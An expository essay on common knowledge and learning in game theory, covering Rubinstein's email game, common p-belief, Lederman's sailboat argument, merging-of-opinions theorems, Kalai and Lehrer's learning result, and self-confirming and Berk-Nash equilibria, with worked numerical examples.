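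No number of confirmations can remove the risk that one general attacks alone. Suppose some plan could. Among all such plans, consider the one that needs the fewest messages to arrive before both generals attack. The general who sends the last message hears nothing more whether or not it arrives, so he attacks in both cases. The other general must then attack even without that message, or the sender might attack alone. But this means the plan doesn't need the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it needs the fewest. So the generals can be sure of never attacking alone only if they never attack, or if they would have attacked together without any messages.

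Generals who accept some risk can do much better. If messengers get through 90% of the time, the first general can send one and attack regardless, and the second can attack only if the messenger arrives. They then attack together nine times out of ten.

Uncertainty about timing can prevent common knowledge even if every message arrives. Suppose an email takes either no time or exactly one minute, and doesn't show when it was sent. A minute after sending it, the sender knows that it has arrived. A minute after receiving it, the receiver knows that the sender knows this. Since the email may have taken a minute, the sender has to wait two minutes to be sure that the receiver knows this much. Each further minute adds two levels of knowledge about what the other knows, but common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so they never reach it. If the email showed when it was sent, its arrival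 would become common knowledge one minute after that time, because both would know that it must have arrived by then.

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses pointed out in 1990 that common knowledge can arise only if everyone comes to know at the same moment that it has arisen, and real clocks and networks are never that exact. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, discuss two solutions. One is to describe the world more coarsely, for example by treating a whole minute as one moment, and the other is to require less than perfect coordination. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, instead redefine common knowledge so that it can arise without simultaneity. Their definition is equivalent to the traditional one when nothing changes over time, and they prove an agreement theorem for it.

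### The email game

Accepting a small risk does not always solve the generals' problem. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that confirmations can make coordination impossible even for players who weigh risks sensibly. The payoffs below come from a variant that Lederman uses.

Lizzi and Joanna like to climb a cliff that is dry on half the days. If it is dry and both come, each gains 1. A climber who comes on a wet day or comes alone loses 2, and one who stays home gets 0. A climber should therefore go only if she thinks there is at least a 2/3 probability that the cliff is dry and her partner will come, because below 2/3 the expected loss from a trip is greater than the expected gain.

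Only Lizzi can see the cliff. When it is dry, her phone automatically messages Joanna's, which automatically confirms. Lizzi's phone then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 0.1 chance of failing, and each climber can see how many messages her own phone has sent.

Suppose the cliff is dry and Lizzi gets no reply. Either her message failed, which has a probability of 0.1, or it arrived and the reply failed, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So she assigns a probability of 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526, to her message having failed.

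| Who is deciding | What she has seen | What she concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Joanna | No message | The cliff is wet with probability 10/11, so she stays at home |
| Lizzi | A dry cliff, but no reply | With probability 0.526, Joanna got no message and is at home |
| Joanna | One message, but no answer to her reply | With probability 0.526, Lizzi got no reply and is at home |
| Lizzi | One reply, but no answer to her second message | With probability 0.526, Joanna got only one message and is at home |

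From the second row on, the climber who is deciding gives her partner at most a 0.474 chance of coming. This is less than the 2/3 she needs, so she stays at home, which gives the next climber a reason to stay at home as well. The same reasoning applies to every later row, however long the table. On an average dry day the phones send ten messages, and however many they send, neither climber goes.

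A more reliable network doesn't help. When a player's phone receives no reply, either the player's last message or the reply to it has failed, and the player's own message is always slightly more likely to be the one that failed. If each message fails with probability ε, the probability that it was the player's own is 1/(2 − ε), which is always above 1/2.

### How common *p*-belief rescues coordination

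The climbers could meet on most dry days if they turned the confirmations off. Lizzi would message Joanna whenever the cliff was dry and then go, believing there was a 0.9 chance that the message had arrived. Joanna would come whenever she got the message. They would meet on 90% of dry days. Joanna would gain 0.9 on average, and Lizzi would gain 0.7 because she would sometimes go alone.

Common *p*-belief explains the difference. Without confirmations, whenever the cliff is dry and the first message has arrived, Lizzi gives that event probability 0.9 and Joanna gives it 1, so it is common 0.9-belief. With confirmations, Lizzi's probability for it drops to 0.474 when no reply comes, even if her message arrived and only the reply was lost. So it is never common *p*-belief that the cliff is dry for any *p* above about 0.474, however many messages get through.

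Lederman notes that, by Monderer and Samet's results, approximate common belief of this kind can be enough for coordination. With these payoffs, *p* has to be at least 2/3. Suppose an event happens only on dry days, and both climbers assign it a probability of at least 2/3 whenever it happens. If each climber goes whenever she assigns it at least that probability, both go whenever it happens, and neither goes when she expects to do better by staying at home. If a wasted trip reduced a climber's payoff by only 0.5, a probability of 1/3 would be enough, and the climbers could meet even with the confirmations on.

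The number of levels of mutual knowledge is therefore a poor guide to whether people can coordinate. After twenty messages, Lizzi and Joanna have many levels of mutual knowledge that the cliff is dry, and they still stay at home. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes the reverse case, in which a mediator informs both players and they coordinate although they have at most mutual knowledge of the game. Suppose a warden messages both climbers on dry days, each message independently has a 0.1 chance of failing, and neither climber replies. A climber who gets the message thinks there is a 0.9 chance that her partner got it too, so she goes. If both get it, they meet at the cliff, though neither knew when she set out that the other knew it was dry.

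Other small changes break the induction. Rubinstein pointed out that the players can coordinate if the exchange must stop after a fixed number of messages. Suppose Joanna's phone confirms once and Lizzi's phone never answers. Joanna then thinks there is a 0.9 chance that her confirmation arrived, and both can go if it did. The players can also coordinate if their phones stop counting. If both phones show "3+" for any number of messages above two, Lizzi can go whenever she sees "3+", because there is a 0.9 chance that Joanna sees it too. When Joanna sees it, she is certain that Lizzi does.

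Researchers disagree about how far the result applies to real communication. Sbardolini cites work by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson in which players can coordinate after finitely many messages if sending them lowers a player's payoff or if players can choose whether to send them. But according to *Faulty Communication*, coordination still fails with more realistic timing and with more than two players, and may still fail when people can decide whether to communicate. Experiments with the email game haven't settled the question.

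### Does anyone have common knowledge?

The philosopher Jane Heal imagined two people at dinner. When a loud quarrel starts at the next table, one grimaces at the other, and the quarrel is out in the open between them. When one drops a piece of potato and the other politely pretends not to notice, the accident isn't out in the open, although both know about it. Lederman calls facts like the quarrel public information. Almost everyone who has written at length about public information accepts that ideal reasoners, at least, would have common knowledge of it.

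Lederman's sailboat example, retold in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025), is an argument against this. Roman and Columba, two ideal reasoners in a game show, can see each other's faces and a toy sailboat. If its mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses when the mast is shorter, or presses alone, pays $100. The mast is 300 cm tall, so it seems completely public that it is taller than 100 cm.

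But nobody can judge height exactly by eye. Say the margin of error is 10 cm. The mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, so for all he knows, it looks 290 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew, it would look 280 cm tall to him. After twenty steps, this reasoning reaches 100 cm, so Roman and Columba lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

There is also a simpler argument for doubt. If something is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is. If knowing requires certainty, one person's faint suspicion that another wasn't listening is enough to destroy common knowledge, and outside mathematics there is nearly always room for such a suspicion.

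Sbardolini reports two replies. The philosopher Richmond Thomason answers that people can know something without being able to rule out every possible doubt. They know that they have hands, although they can't refute a sceptic, and in normal circumstances with little at stake they can have common knowledge in the same way. Daniel Immerman rejects the premise about the margin of error, because people sometimes know that a thing could not look a certain way. This is plausible for a margin of 10 cm but harder to believe for a millimetre, and Lederman's chain works just as well with 2,000 small steps.

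Bozdag and Roy accept that Roman and Columba lack common knowledge in the endless-chain sense, but argue that Lewis's original account still applies. On his account, a fact is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs gives everyone reason to believe that it holds, that the others also have reason to believe it holds, and that the fact is true. The members must also share standards of reasoning. For Roman and Columba, this state of affairs is the open stage on which they can see the boat and each other.

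Roman's reason to believe that the mast is about 300 cm tall doesn't rule out 290 cm, but he has no reason to believe that it is 290 cm. If it were, Columba would have reason to believe that it was between 280 and 300 cm. But Roman has no reason to think that she believes this, because he has no reason to think that the mast is 290 cm tall. Repeated reasoning about what each considers possible therefore reaches heights below 100 cm, but what each has reason to believe stays at about 300 cm. However, Bozdag and Roy assume that the open stage gives Roman and Columba the reasons that Lewis requires. They show that Lewis's kind of common knowledge is compatible with Lederman's argument, but they don't show that such reasons are strong enough to act on.

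What players must know about each other to coordinate depends on the stakes, so we need probabilities. In *Being realistic about common knowledge*, Paternotte (2011) uses Lewis's account to define common knowledge in a way meant to fit people with limited minds, and shows that this definition is formally equivalent to probabilistic common belief. Sbardolini objects that Lederman's argument also works against probabilistic common belief.

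The objection is right for high probabilities, as with Kajii and Morris's noisy dial. If the mast is as likely to look taller to the other player as to look shorter, a player whose reading is right at the cut-off for pressing believes there is only about a 1/2 chance that the other's reading is above it. But 1/2 is more than enough in this game. Pressing together earns $1,000 and pressing alone costs $100, so a player needs to believe there is only a 1/11 chance that the other will press. If they plan to press whenever the mast looks taller than 120 cm, a player who sees 121 cm can still expect to gain about $450. If the two amounts were swapped, the players would need a probability of 10/11, and an induction like the climbers' would stop them from pressing.

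Sbardolini accepts the sceptical arguments for ordinary people, but thinks the ideally rational people in economists' models do have common knowledge. The philosopher Daniel Greco had warned that if nobody has it, we must give up many explanations in linguistics and economics. Sbardolini answers that these theories describe ideal people, who differ from us in kind. Physicists can treat a smooth table as nearly frictionless, because a ball rolls further as friction decreases. But extra levels of mutual knowledge bring the players in the email game no closer to meeting until they have every level. Sbardolini compares this sudden change to water turning into steam.

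But the sudden change appears only if we measure closeness to common knowledge by counting levels. If we measure it by common *p*-belief, it stays at 0.474 however many messages Lizzi and Joanna exchange. They are never close to common knowledge, so it is no surprise that they don't behave as if they had it.

Lederman suggests that the email game may be evidence against the importance of common knowledge. Many people feel strongly that it would be rational to go to the cliff after a few confirmations. If they are right, the mistake may be to assume that the players are commonly certain of each other's rationality. Lizzi may doubt that Joanna would follow the induction all the way, or that Joanna expects her to, and if Lizzi doubts this enough, she should go. But the better the two know each other's reasoning, the less they can doubt it in these ways.

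Lederman also conjectures that a few levels of mutual knowledge are enough to explain how public information affects ordinary people. Sbardolini gives the example of two pedestrians walking towards each other on a busy pavement. Each looks at the other and guesses which way the other will go. Sometimes they guess wrong and both step to the same side. They then try again, each having seen what the other did.

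## Learning to predict other players

Two pedestrians who step to the same side learn a little about each other. People who meet repeatedly can learn to predict one another in this way, without an announcement or a focal point. How well they learn depends on what each thought possible at the start.

### When forecasts merge

In the simplest case, two people watch the same events and can't influence them. Suppose Petra and Quinn see the same endless series of coin tosses and both follow Bayes' rule, but start with different priors. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the forecasts of two such people merge under one condition.

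QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* states and proves the theorem. Suppose Quinn assigns probability zero to every event to which Petra assigns zero. (Mathematicians say his probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to hers.) Then, with probability 1 according to Quinn, the distance between their forecasts shrinks to zero. This distance is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the rest of the series, however far ahead.

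Petra may be less confident than Quinn that their predictions will merge. Suppose Quinn is certain that the coin is fair, while Petra thinks it is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. She rules out nothing that he considers possible, so the condition holds. Quinn is certain that tails will eventually come up, after which both will expect heads half the time. But Petra thinks there is a 1/2 chance that every toss will land heads. In that case, she would grow more certain that the coin has two heads, while Quinn would still give heads a probability of 1/2 on each toss. For both to be certain of merging, they must assign probability zero to exactly the same events.

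The lecture also simulates a sceptic, who at first gives heads a probability of 1/9, and an optimist, who gives it 8/9, watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are about one percentage point apart. The distance between their forecasts for the whole future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, so they still disagree noticeably about some events, such as whether the long-run share of heads will be above a certain figure.

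Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to this simulation. Both people spread their probability over a continuum of possible biases, so both assign probability zero to a long-run share of exactly 65%. The theorem's guarantee holds with probability 1 under their own beliefs, so it doesn't cover an event to which they both assign zero. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem ensures that their beliefs merge in this case.

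### Close forecasts that are both wrong

Two forecasters can also come close to agreeing while both miss something obvious. Suppose both assume that a coin's tosses are independent and only its bias is unknown. One starts from a Beta(1,1) prior, which is equivalent to having already seen one head and one tail. The other starts from Beta(5,1), equivalent to five heads and one tail. Each calculates the probability of heads on the next toss by dividing the number of heads so far by the number of tosses so far, including the imaginary tosses in both counts.

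They then watch 100 tosses that strictly alternate, starting with heads.

| | Forecast of heads at the start | After 50 heads and 50 tails |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 1/2 = 0.50 | 51/102 = 0.50 |
| Beta(5,1) | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | 55/106 ≈ 0.52 |

Anyone who noticed the alternating pattern would be confident that the next toss will be heads. The two forecasters nearly agree, and more alternating tosses would bring them closer. But neither will ever notice the pattern, because they look only at the totals and their priors assign zero probability to the tosses alternating for ever.

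A small change to the prior would have been enough. Suppose a third forecaster assigns probability 0.01 to "the tosses alternate, starting with heads" and otherwise agrees with the first. After ten alternating tosses, she assigns the pattern a probability of about 0.97.

Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proves a version of the merging theorem that doesn't require the forecasters to agree about which events have probability zero. A gambler bets against each forecaster at the odds implied by that forecaster's probabilities. He can bet so that either the forecasts converge or his winnings from at least one forecaster grow without limit, or both. Someone who always bet everything on the alternating pattern would multiply her money about 10³¹ times in 100 tosses against the first forecaster, and would also make a fortune from the second.

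Vovk also quotes a remark that the statistician Philip Dawid adapted from Harold Jeffreys. Once people have applied a law to a lot of data without finding a systematic discrepancy, their confidence in its next prediction "approaches certainty whether the law is true or not".

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Players are harder to predict than coin tosses because they respond to each other. Nevertheless, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) prove in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that players learn to predict each other under certain conditions.

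In their theorem, the same players repeat the same game forever and see every move. Each player knows her own payoffs but doesn't need to know the others', and she gives later payoffs less weight than earlier ones. She has a prior over the other players' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and always does what is best given her beliefs.

The crucial premise concerns her prior. In a working paper of the same title, Kalai and Lehrer (1990) require each player's beliefs to contain a grain of truth, meaning that she gives some positive probability to the strategy the other player actually uses. The players then eventually predict the future course of the game accurately, and they play as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. (In the 1993 version, a weaker condition is enough.)

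To see how a grain of truth grows, suppose Otto and a partner exchange parcels every week. Each either sends the goods they promised, which counts as cooperating, or sends an empty box. Nora will soon take over from the partner and has been watching. At the start, she gave a probability of 0.01 to "Otto always cooperates" and 0.99 to "Otto decides at random each week, with equal chances". If he always cooperates, ten cooperative moves in a row are certain, but if he decides at random, their probability is only 1/1,024. So after seeing ten of them, she gives "always cooperates" a probability of

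0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.91.

She now thinks there is about a 96% chance that he will cooperate next week. If her prior for "always cooperates" had been one in a million, she would have needed 24 weeks instead of ten to become this confident. If it had been zero, she would never have become confident that he always cooperates.

The grain of truth lets us apply Blackwell and Dubins's theorem with the actual probabilities of play in place of Quinn's. If Nora gives Otto's true strategy a weight of 0.01, she gives every possible course of the game at least 0.01 times its true probability, so anything she assigns probability zero has true probability zero. Her forecasts therefore merge with the true probabilities, with probability 1 under the true probabilities and not just under her own.

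Learning can be slow. According to *The speed of rational learning* (1999), errors in short-run forecasts shrink in proportion to 1/√*t* after *t* rounds, with increasingly rare exceptions. Players may therefore need a hundred times as many rounds to reduce the error to a tenth. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sandroni, 2000) weakens Kalai and Lehrer's condition of absolute continuity to "almost absolute continuity", which is both necessary and sufficient for convergence.

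### What the players don't learn

Suppose Nora had divided her 0.01 probability equally between two strategies, "always cooperates" and "cooperates until betrayed". In the second, Otto sends goods until he receives an empty box, then sends only empty boxes from then on. As long as nobody defects, both strategies produce the same moves. After ten weeks, the probability of each would have risen from 0.005 to about 0.46, and the two would still be equally likely after ten thousand weeks.

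Once Nora has taken over, she could find out how Otto would respond to cheating by sending an empty box, but she may have good reason not to. Suppose his goods are worth 3 to her, her own cost her 1, and each week's payoff counts for 10% less than the previous week's. We can ignore the small chance that he decides at random. If she always cooperates, she gets 2 a week, which is worth 20 in total. Always cheating would get her 30 if he always cooperates but only 3 if he retaliates, which averages 16.5. So she keeps cooperating and never finds out.

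Kalai and Lehrer's players learn the path of play, meaning the moves they actually make. If a player randomises, the others learn the probabilities of that player's moves. They may never learn how anyone would respond to a move that nobody makes, and their untested beliefs about such responses can keep a pattern of behaviour going.

They may not learn each other's payoffs either. Otto may cooperate because he is honest or because he fears that Nora would retaliate. Kalai and Lehrer show that if players start from an equilibrium of a game in which they don't know each other's payoffs, they eventually play as if they did. They can play this way without knowing the payoffs.

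If Otto would in fact cooperate whatever happened, Nora could raise her total from 20 to 30 by cheating, so their actual strategies aren't best responses to each other, as an equilibrium requires. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, explains how Kalai and Lehrer deal with such cases. They change the strategies only at points that the game never reaches, so that each player would respond there as the other expects. The altered strategies form an equilibrium, at least approximately, and lead to nearly the same moves as the original ones.

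### Why caution isn't enough

The theorem doesn't explain how a grain of truth gets into a player's prior. She could give some probability to every strategy the other player might use, but Nachbar points out that no forecasting rule works against all of them. In Rowena and Colin's game of matching pennies, Rowena wins if the coins match. Whatever rule she uses to forecast Colin's moves, there is a strategy that plays tails when her rule gives heads a probability above 1/2, and heads otherwise. Against this strategy, her probability is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round.

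Rowena therefore has to leave some strategies out. That would be enough if Colin never used them, but Nachbar shows why she can't count on this. Suppose each player expects the other to always play heads, always play tails, or toss the coin each time. Each gives all three some probability, and so would learn to predict any of them. But none of the three is a best response to such beliefs. If Colin may be someone who always plays the same side, Rowena should see what he plays in the first round and copy it from then on. Colin should likewise play the opposite of her first move, so each should use a strategy that the other has left out.

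Suppose both open with heads. From the second round on, Rowena plays heads and Colin plays tails. Once she has seen him play both sides, she is certain that he is tossing the coin. Heads and tails are equally good against a fair coin toss, so she has no reason to change. She loses every one of these rounds and never doubts her explanation.

The same thing can happen to players who want their choices to match. If they choose different sides in the first round, each may switch to the other's choice and stay there, so their choices never match. Nachbar notes that real people would probably find a way to talk, but he is asking whether repeated play is enough by itself.

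A longer list of strategies doesn't solve the problem. Suppose some definite strategy is a best response to Rowena's beliefs. Colin could work out her next move and play the opposite, so that she loses every round. If she could learn to predict his moves, she would adapt and stop losing, so her original strategy can be optimal only if her beliefs prevent her from learning to predict them. But Colin's strategy is hardly more complicated than hers, so any even-handed list that includes hers should include his too.

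So either she can't learn to predict everything on the list, or her best response isn't on the list. If the same is true of Colin, each may end up using a strategy that the other never considered. Randomising doesn't help, because if a strategy that involves coin tosses is a best response, so is every definite strategy that the tosses might produce.

Nachbar proves this for lists that are neutral in a precise sense. For example, they don't depend on the payoffs, treat both players alike, and include trivial variants of any strategy they contain. His result holds for matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some coordination games, however patient the players are. If the players are impatient enough, it holds for every two-player game in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is never worse than any alternative.

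He doesn't claim that prediction must fail, or even that failure is likely. Players can satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions if their priors already favour strategies that fit together, but then they have solved part of the problem before the first round. (*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes a rich class of strategies that meets the grain of truth condition, for players who share a theoretical device called a reflective oracle.)

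Players who fail to predict each other's moves may still seem well adapted to each other to an outside observer. In a learning model called fictitious play, each player treats the other as a coin of unknown bias, as the forecasters with Beta priors did, and plays a best response. In matching pennies, each comes to believe that the other is choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. The long-run frequencies fit this belief, although typically neither player randomises. In some games with more players or more moves, play follows cycles that an observer would spot at once but the players never notice.

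### Players whose payoffs are unknown

Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove an impossibility result that makes no assumptions about the players' priors or about how they learn from each other's moves. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner a treat. The treat is an ice cream if both coins show heads, a milk shake if both show tails, and a coke or a bag of crisps if they differ, depending on who played heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

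As in the ordinary game, whichever definite moves Rowena and Colin chose, the loser would do better to turn the coin over. A good predictor would foresee this, so both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises.

A perfectly rational player randomises only if both moves are worth exactly the same to her. If Colin expects Rowena to play heads with probability 0.127, for example, his two moves are worth the same to him only if his payoffs satisfy an exact equation. After any number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so he could have reached only finitely many forecasts. If his payoffs could lie anywhere in a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy one of the corresponding equations is zero. The same is true of Rowena. So neither player randomises in any round, and in every round at least one of them has made a bad forecast.

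James Jordan had used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Patient players might instead make definite moves that depend on each other in predictable ways. Foster and Young rule this out for games whose payoffs are close to those of ordinary matching pennies. Each player can guarantee an average of about zero by tossing a fair coin, and the two payoffs always add up to about zero. If both predict well, neither can expect much more than zero. But a player who foresaw a definite move could get more by winning that round and tossing a coin from then on. Both could therefore predict well only if both randomised for many rounds in a row, which again has probability zero.

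In their full theorem, nature draws the payoffs once from a continuous distribution, and the players learn only from the moves they observe. With probability 1, at least one player's forecasting errors don't shrink to zero, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. This doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer's result, because such players' priors almost never meet its conditions.

The result depends on perfect rationality. Suppose each payoff differs from a win or loss of 1 by at most 0.005. If both players tossed fair coins, each could learn the other's probabilities exactly, and neither could gain more than 0.01 a round by doing anything else. Players who accept nearly the best payoff may therefore be able to predict each other when perfect optimisers can't.

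### Does merging make opinions objective?

Bayesians usually allow rational people to have very different priors, and critics object that this turns science into a matter of personal opinion. Bayesians commonly reply by citing merging theorems, arguing that the initial differences don't matter because shared evidence will remove them. Nielsen and Stewart quote several defenders of this view in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, including Patrick Suppes, who wrote in 1966 that a well-designed experiment will "swamp divergent prior distributions".

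Nielsen and Stewart think the reply fails, and they first consider finite amounts of evidence. One of their examples can be adapted to Rosa and Lena, the sisters who give their painting a 90% and a 20% chance of being genuine. Someone tosses a fair coin. Before seeing how it landed, both sisters give a probability of 1/2 to the claim that either the painting is genuine and the coin landed heads, or it is a copy and the coin landed tails. When they see heads, Rosa's probability for this claim rises to 90% and Lena's falls to 20%, so the same evidence has turned their agreement into a large disagreement.

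Evidence can also widen an existing disagreement, even when neither person makes a mistake in reasoning. In another example, one polling expert gives a party a 42% chance of winning an election and a second gives it 58%. They then learn who won both parties' primaries. The first thinks the party has picked its weaker candidate and lowers the estimate to 33%, while the second thinks it has picked its stronger one and raises the estimate to 67%.

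The guarantee of merging needs absolute continuity, even if a defender answers that it was only ever a claim about the long run. Nielsen and Stewart work out what happens without absolute continuity. They assume that any finite sequence of observations that one person considers possible, the other does too, and that the evidence eventually settles every question. They then split the first person's prior into two parts. One is absolutely continuous with respect to the second person's prior, and the other puts all its weight on events to which the second person assigns probability zero. If the absolutely continuous part has weight δ, the first person must give probability δ to merging, 1 − δ to polarising, and zero to anything in between. Polarising means that the distance between their forecasts goes to its maximum of 1.

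Petra's prior, for example, gives probability one half to the coin being fair, as Quinn expects, and one half to it landing heads every time, which Quinn gives probability zero. She should therefore think their opinions are equally likely to merge or polarise. If they polarise, it will be because the coin lands heads every time and Quinn's prior keeps him from believing it.

Defenders can't simply drop absolute continuity, because it is necessary for merging as well as sufficient. Kalai and Lehrer proved this in 1994, as Stewart and Nielsen note in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*. Stewart and Nielsen extend merging to sets of priors and to people whose evidence leaves them uncertain, but they still have to restrict which priors people may have.

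Rationality does not seem to require absolute continuity either. There are uncountably many infinite sequences of coin tosses, so no prior can give all of them a positive probability. People have to assign zero to some possibilities, and Bayes' rule does not determine which. The condition also has little to do with how close two opinions are. It allows one person to give an event a probability of 99% and another 1%, but it does not allow one to give it one in a million and the other zero.

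Even where the condition holds, the guarantee is only that people assign probability 1 to merging. The philosopher Clark Glymour similarly complained that the related theorem that Bayesians converge to the truth shows only that they are certain they will.

The defenders' case is probably strongest in fields where researchers already share a family of models. The sceptic and the optimist who disagreed about a coin's bias came to nearly the same forecast, and many scientific disputes may be like theirs. Nielsen and Stewart reply that someone would have to show this by studying actual scientists. John Earman has considered the idea that shared judgements about what has probability zero help to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart object that this comes close to assuming the agreement in question. On this definition, the two forecasters who missed the alternating tosses could also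 belong to one community, because they assign zero probability to exactly the same events, including the alternating pattern they were observing.

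## Stable behaviour that rests on false beliefs about the world

The two forecasters who missed the alternating tosses had the evidence in front of them. People can also keep a false belief because their own choices prevent them from seeing the evidence.

Two travellers go to the same market every day. One road is safe and is worth 1 to each of them. The other is worth 3 if its bridge is sound and nothing if it isn't, because a traveller would then have to turn back. The bridge is sound, but both travellers give this a probability of only 0.2. They expect the other road to be worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so they take the safe one. Each knows what the other believes and correctly predicts which road the other will take. But they learn nothing about the bridge unless they go to it, so they may avoid it forever.

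### How wrong the players can be

Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, require each player's strategy to be a best response to her beliefs about the others' play, and these beliefs to be correct along the path of play. Her beliefs about moves that nobody makes can be wrong. Nora, for example, kept sending Otto goods because she thought he might retaliate if she stopped, and she could not learn from what she saw whether he would.

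This definition covers beliefs about other players, but not beliefs about a bridge. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) uses a slightly broader definition that covers the travellers. A player has to be right about the probabilities of the outcomes of the actions she takes, but she may be wrong about the outcomes of actions she doesn't take. In a Nash equilibrium she would have to be right about both, so the travellers would take the other road.

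Kalai and Lehrer (1995), in *Subjective games and equilibria*, don't assume that players know what game they are playing. Each player has only a subjective assessment of what her actions lead to. In a subjective equilibrium she does what is best given this assessment, and nothing she observes contradicts it. She may have the rules wrong, or not even realise that there are other players. A farmer may think that the price of eggs depends only on the season, for instance, when it also depends on how many eggs his neighbour sells. If the neighbour always sells the same number, he will never find out. (Later authors have extended the idea to embedded agents, which treat their own behaviour as part of the world they predict.)

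In Esponda and Pouzo's Berk–Nash equilibrium, players can be wrong even about things they observe every day. Each player considers a limited set of possibilities, which may leave out the truth. Her belief has to fit her observations at least as well as anything else in the set, but it may still fit them badly. The concept is partly named after the statistician Robert Berk, who worked out in 1966 what a Bayesian ends up believing when the truth isn't among the possibilities she considers.

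| Equilibrium | What a player must get right | What she may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | What follows from every action open to her | Nothing that affects her choice |
| Self-confirming | What follows from the actions she takes | What would follow from other actions |
| Subjective | The probabilities of what she observes | The rules, the other players, and what would follow from other actions |
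| Berk–Nash | Nothing, but no belief she considers may fit better | All of these, and the probabilities of what she observes |

### Is it worth testing the bridge?

One crossing would settle the matter. Suppose a payoff tomorrow counts δ times as much as the same payoff today, where δ is the discount factor. A lone traveller who tries the other road expects to get 0.6 that day instead of 1, so the test costs her 0.4. With probability 0.2 she finds that the bridge is sound and gains 2 on every later day. Otherwise she goes back to the safe road. A gain of 1 a day from tomorrow on is worth δ/(1 − δ) today, so she should run the test if

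0.2 × 2 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.4,

which means that δ must be at least 1/2.

The less likely she thinks the bridge is to be sound, the more patient she has to be. If she gives it a probability of 0.01, δ must be at least about 0.98. If she gives it zero, no amount of patience is enough.

Now suppose there are two travellers, and each can see how the other's journey went. If one tests the bridge, the other gets the same information without bearing the 0.4 cost, so each prefers the other to do it. When δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, the test is worth its cost to the two of them together but not to either alone. They can solve this if the other traveller pays the one who runs the test. At δ = 0.4, the test leaves the traveller who runs it 0.13 worse off and the other 0.27 better off, so a payment of 0.2 would make both willing.

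Two patient travellers may each wait for the other to test the bridge. Suppose δ is 0.9, and each tests it with the same probability every day until one of them has done so. In equilibrium this probability is 4/9, because each would rather wait if the other were more likely to go, and would rather go at once if the other were less likely to. There is a 31% chance that neither goes on the first day. With more travellers, each is less likely to test the bridge, and the chance that nobody goes on the first day rises towards 56%.

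A test can also mislead. Suppose fog closes a sound bridge one day in ten, and a traveller who has to turn back can't tell fog from damage. With δ at 0.9, a lone traveller still thinks the bridge is worth one try. If she goes on a foggy day, her probability that it is sound falls from 0.2 to about 0.024, and a second try is no longer worthwhile. So even a patient Bayesian has a one in ten chance of giving up a sound bridge for good. Economists have studied many such problems, which they call bandit problems after slot machines whose odds a gambler can learn only by playing.

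Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Self confirming equilibrium and Lucas critique*, compare this trap with a mistake that the economist Robert Lucas warned about. A government that is wrong about how people would respond to a new policy may introduce it and learn from the results that it was wrong. In a bad self-confirming equilibrium, people's actions produce no such evidence, so people can escape only by experimenting enough with actions they normally avoid. A traveller who wrongly trusts a broken bridge finds out the first time she uses it, but one who wrongly distrusts a sound bridge may never find out. A reckless neighbour who is sure that every bridge is sound could therefore help the two travellers by crossing, provided they see her arrive at the market early.

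### What knowing others' payoffs rules out

Suppose the other road has a gatekeeper instead of a bridge, and the travellers stay away because they expect him to turn them back. This is also a self-confirming equilibrium, since nobody ever goes there and finds out what he would do. But if the travellers know that he earns a fee from everyone he lets through, they can work out that he would open the gate.

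Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define a rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone observes the path of play and players also use what they know about each other's payoffs. Each player's strategy must be best for her at every point the others could bring about, even if play never reaches it, and the others expect her to follow such a strategy. The definition doesn't require this at points she could reach only by departing from her own strategy, because if she surprised the others in that way, they might reasonably conclude that they had been wrong about what she wants.

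Knowing both the payoffs and the path of play can rule out more than knowing either one alone. Suppose the gatekeeper gains from opening the gate only if the ferry further down the road is running, and everyone can see that it runs every day. A traveller who knows the gatekeeper's payoffs can work out that he will open the gate, because she knows that he can see the ferry too. If she thought he believed the ferry had stopped, she might stay away, even though she knew his payoffs and had seen it running herself.

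Two players can also disagree about a third. The following story has the same structure as a game by Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps that Dekel and colleagues discuss. Ines and Marek run a shop together and each earn 1. Either can take a dispute to an arbitrator, who will award 3 to one of them and nothing to the other. Each thinks he would favour the other, so neither goes to him. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, but no Nash equilibrium has this outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, both would have the same, correct belief about the arbitrator, and whatever the odds of his decision, at least one of them would expect 1.5 or more from going, which is more than the 1 they earn now.

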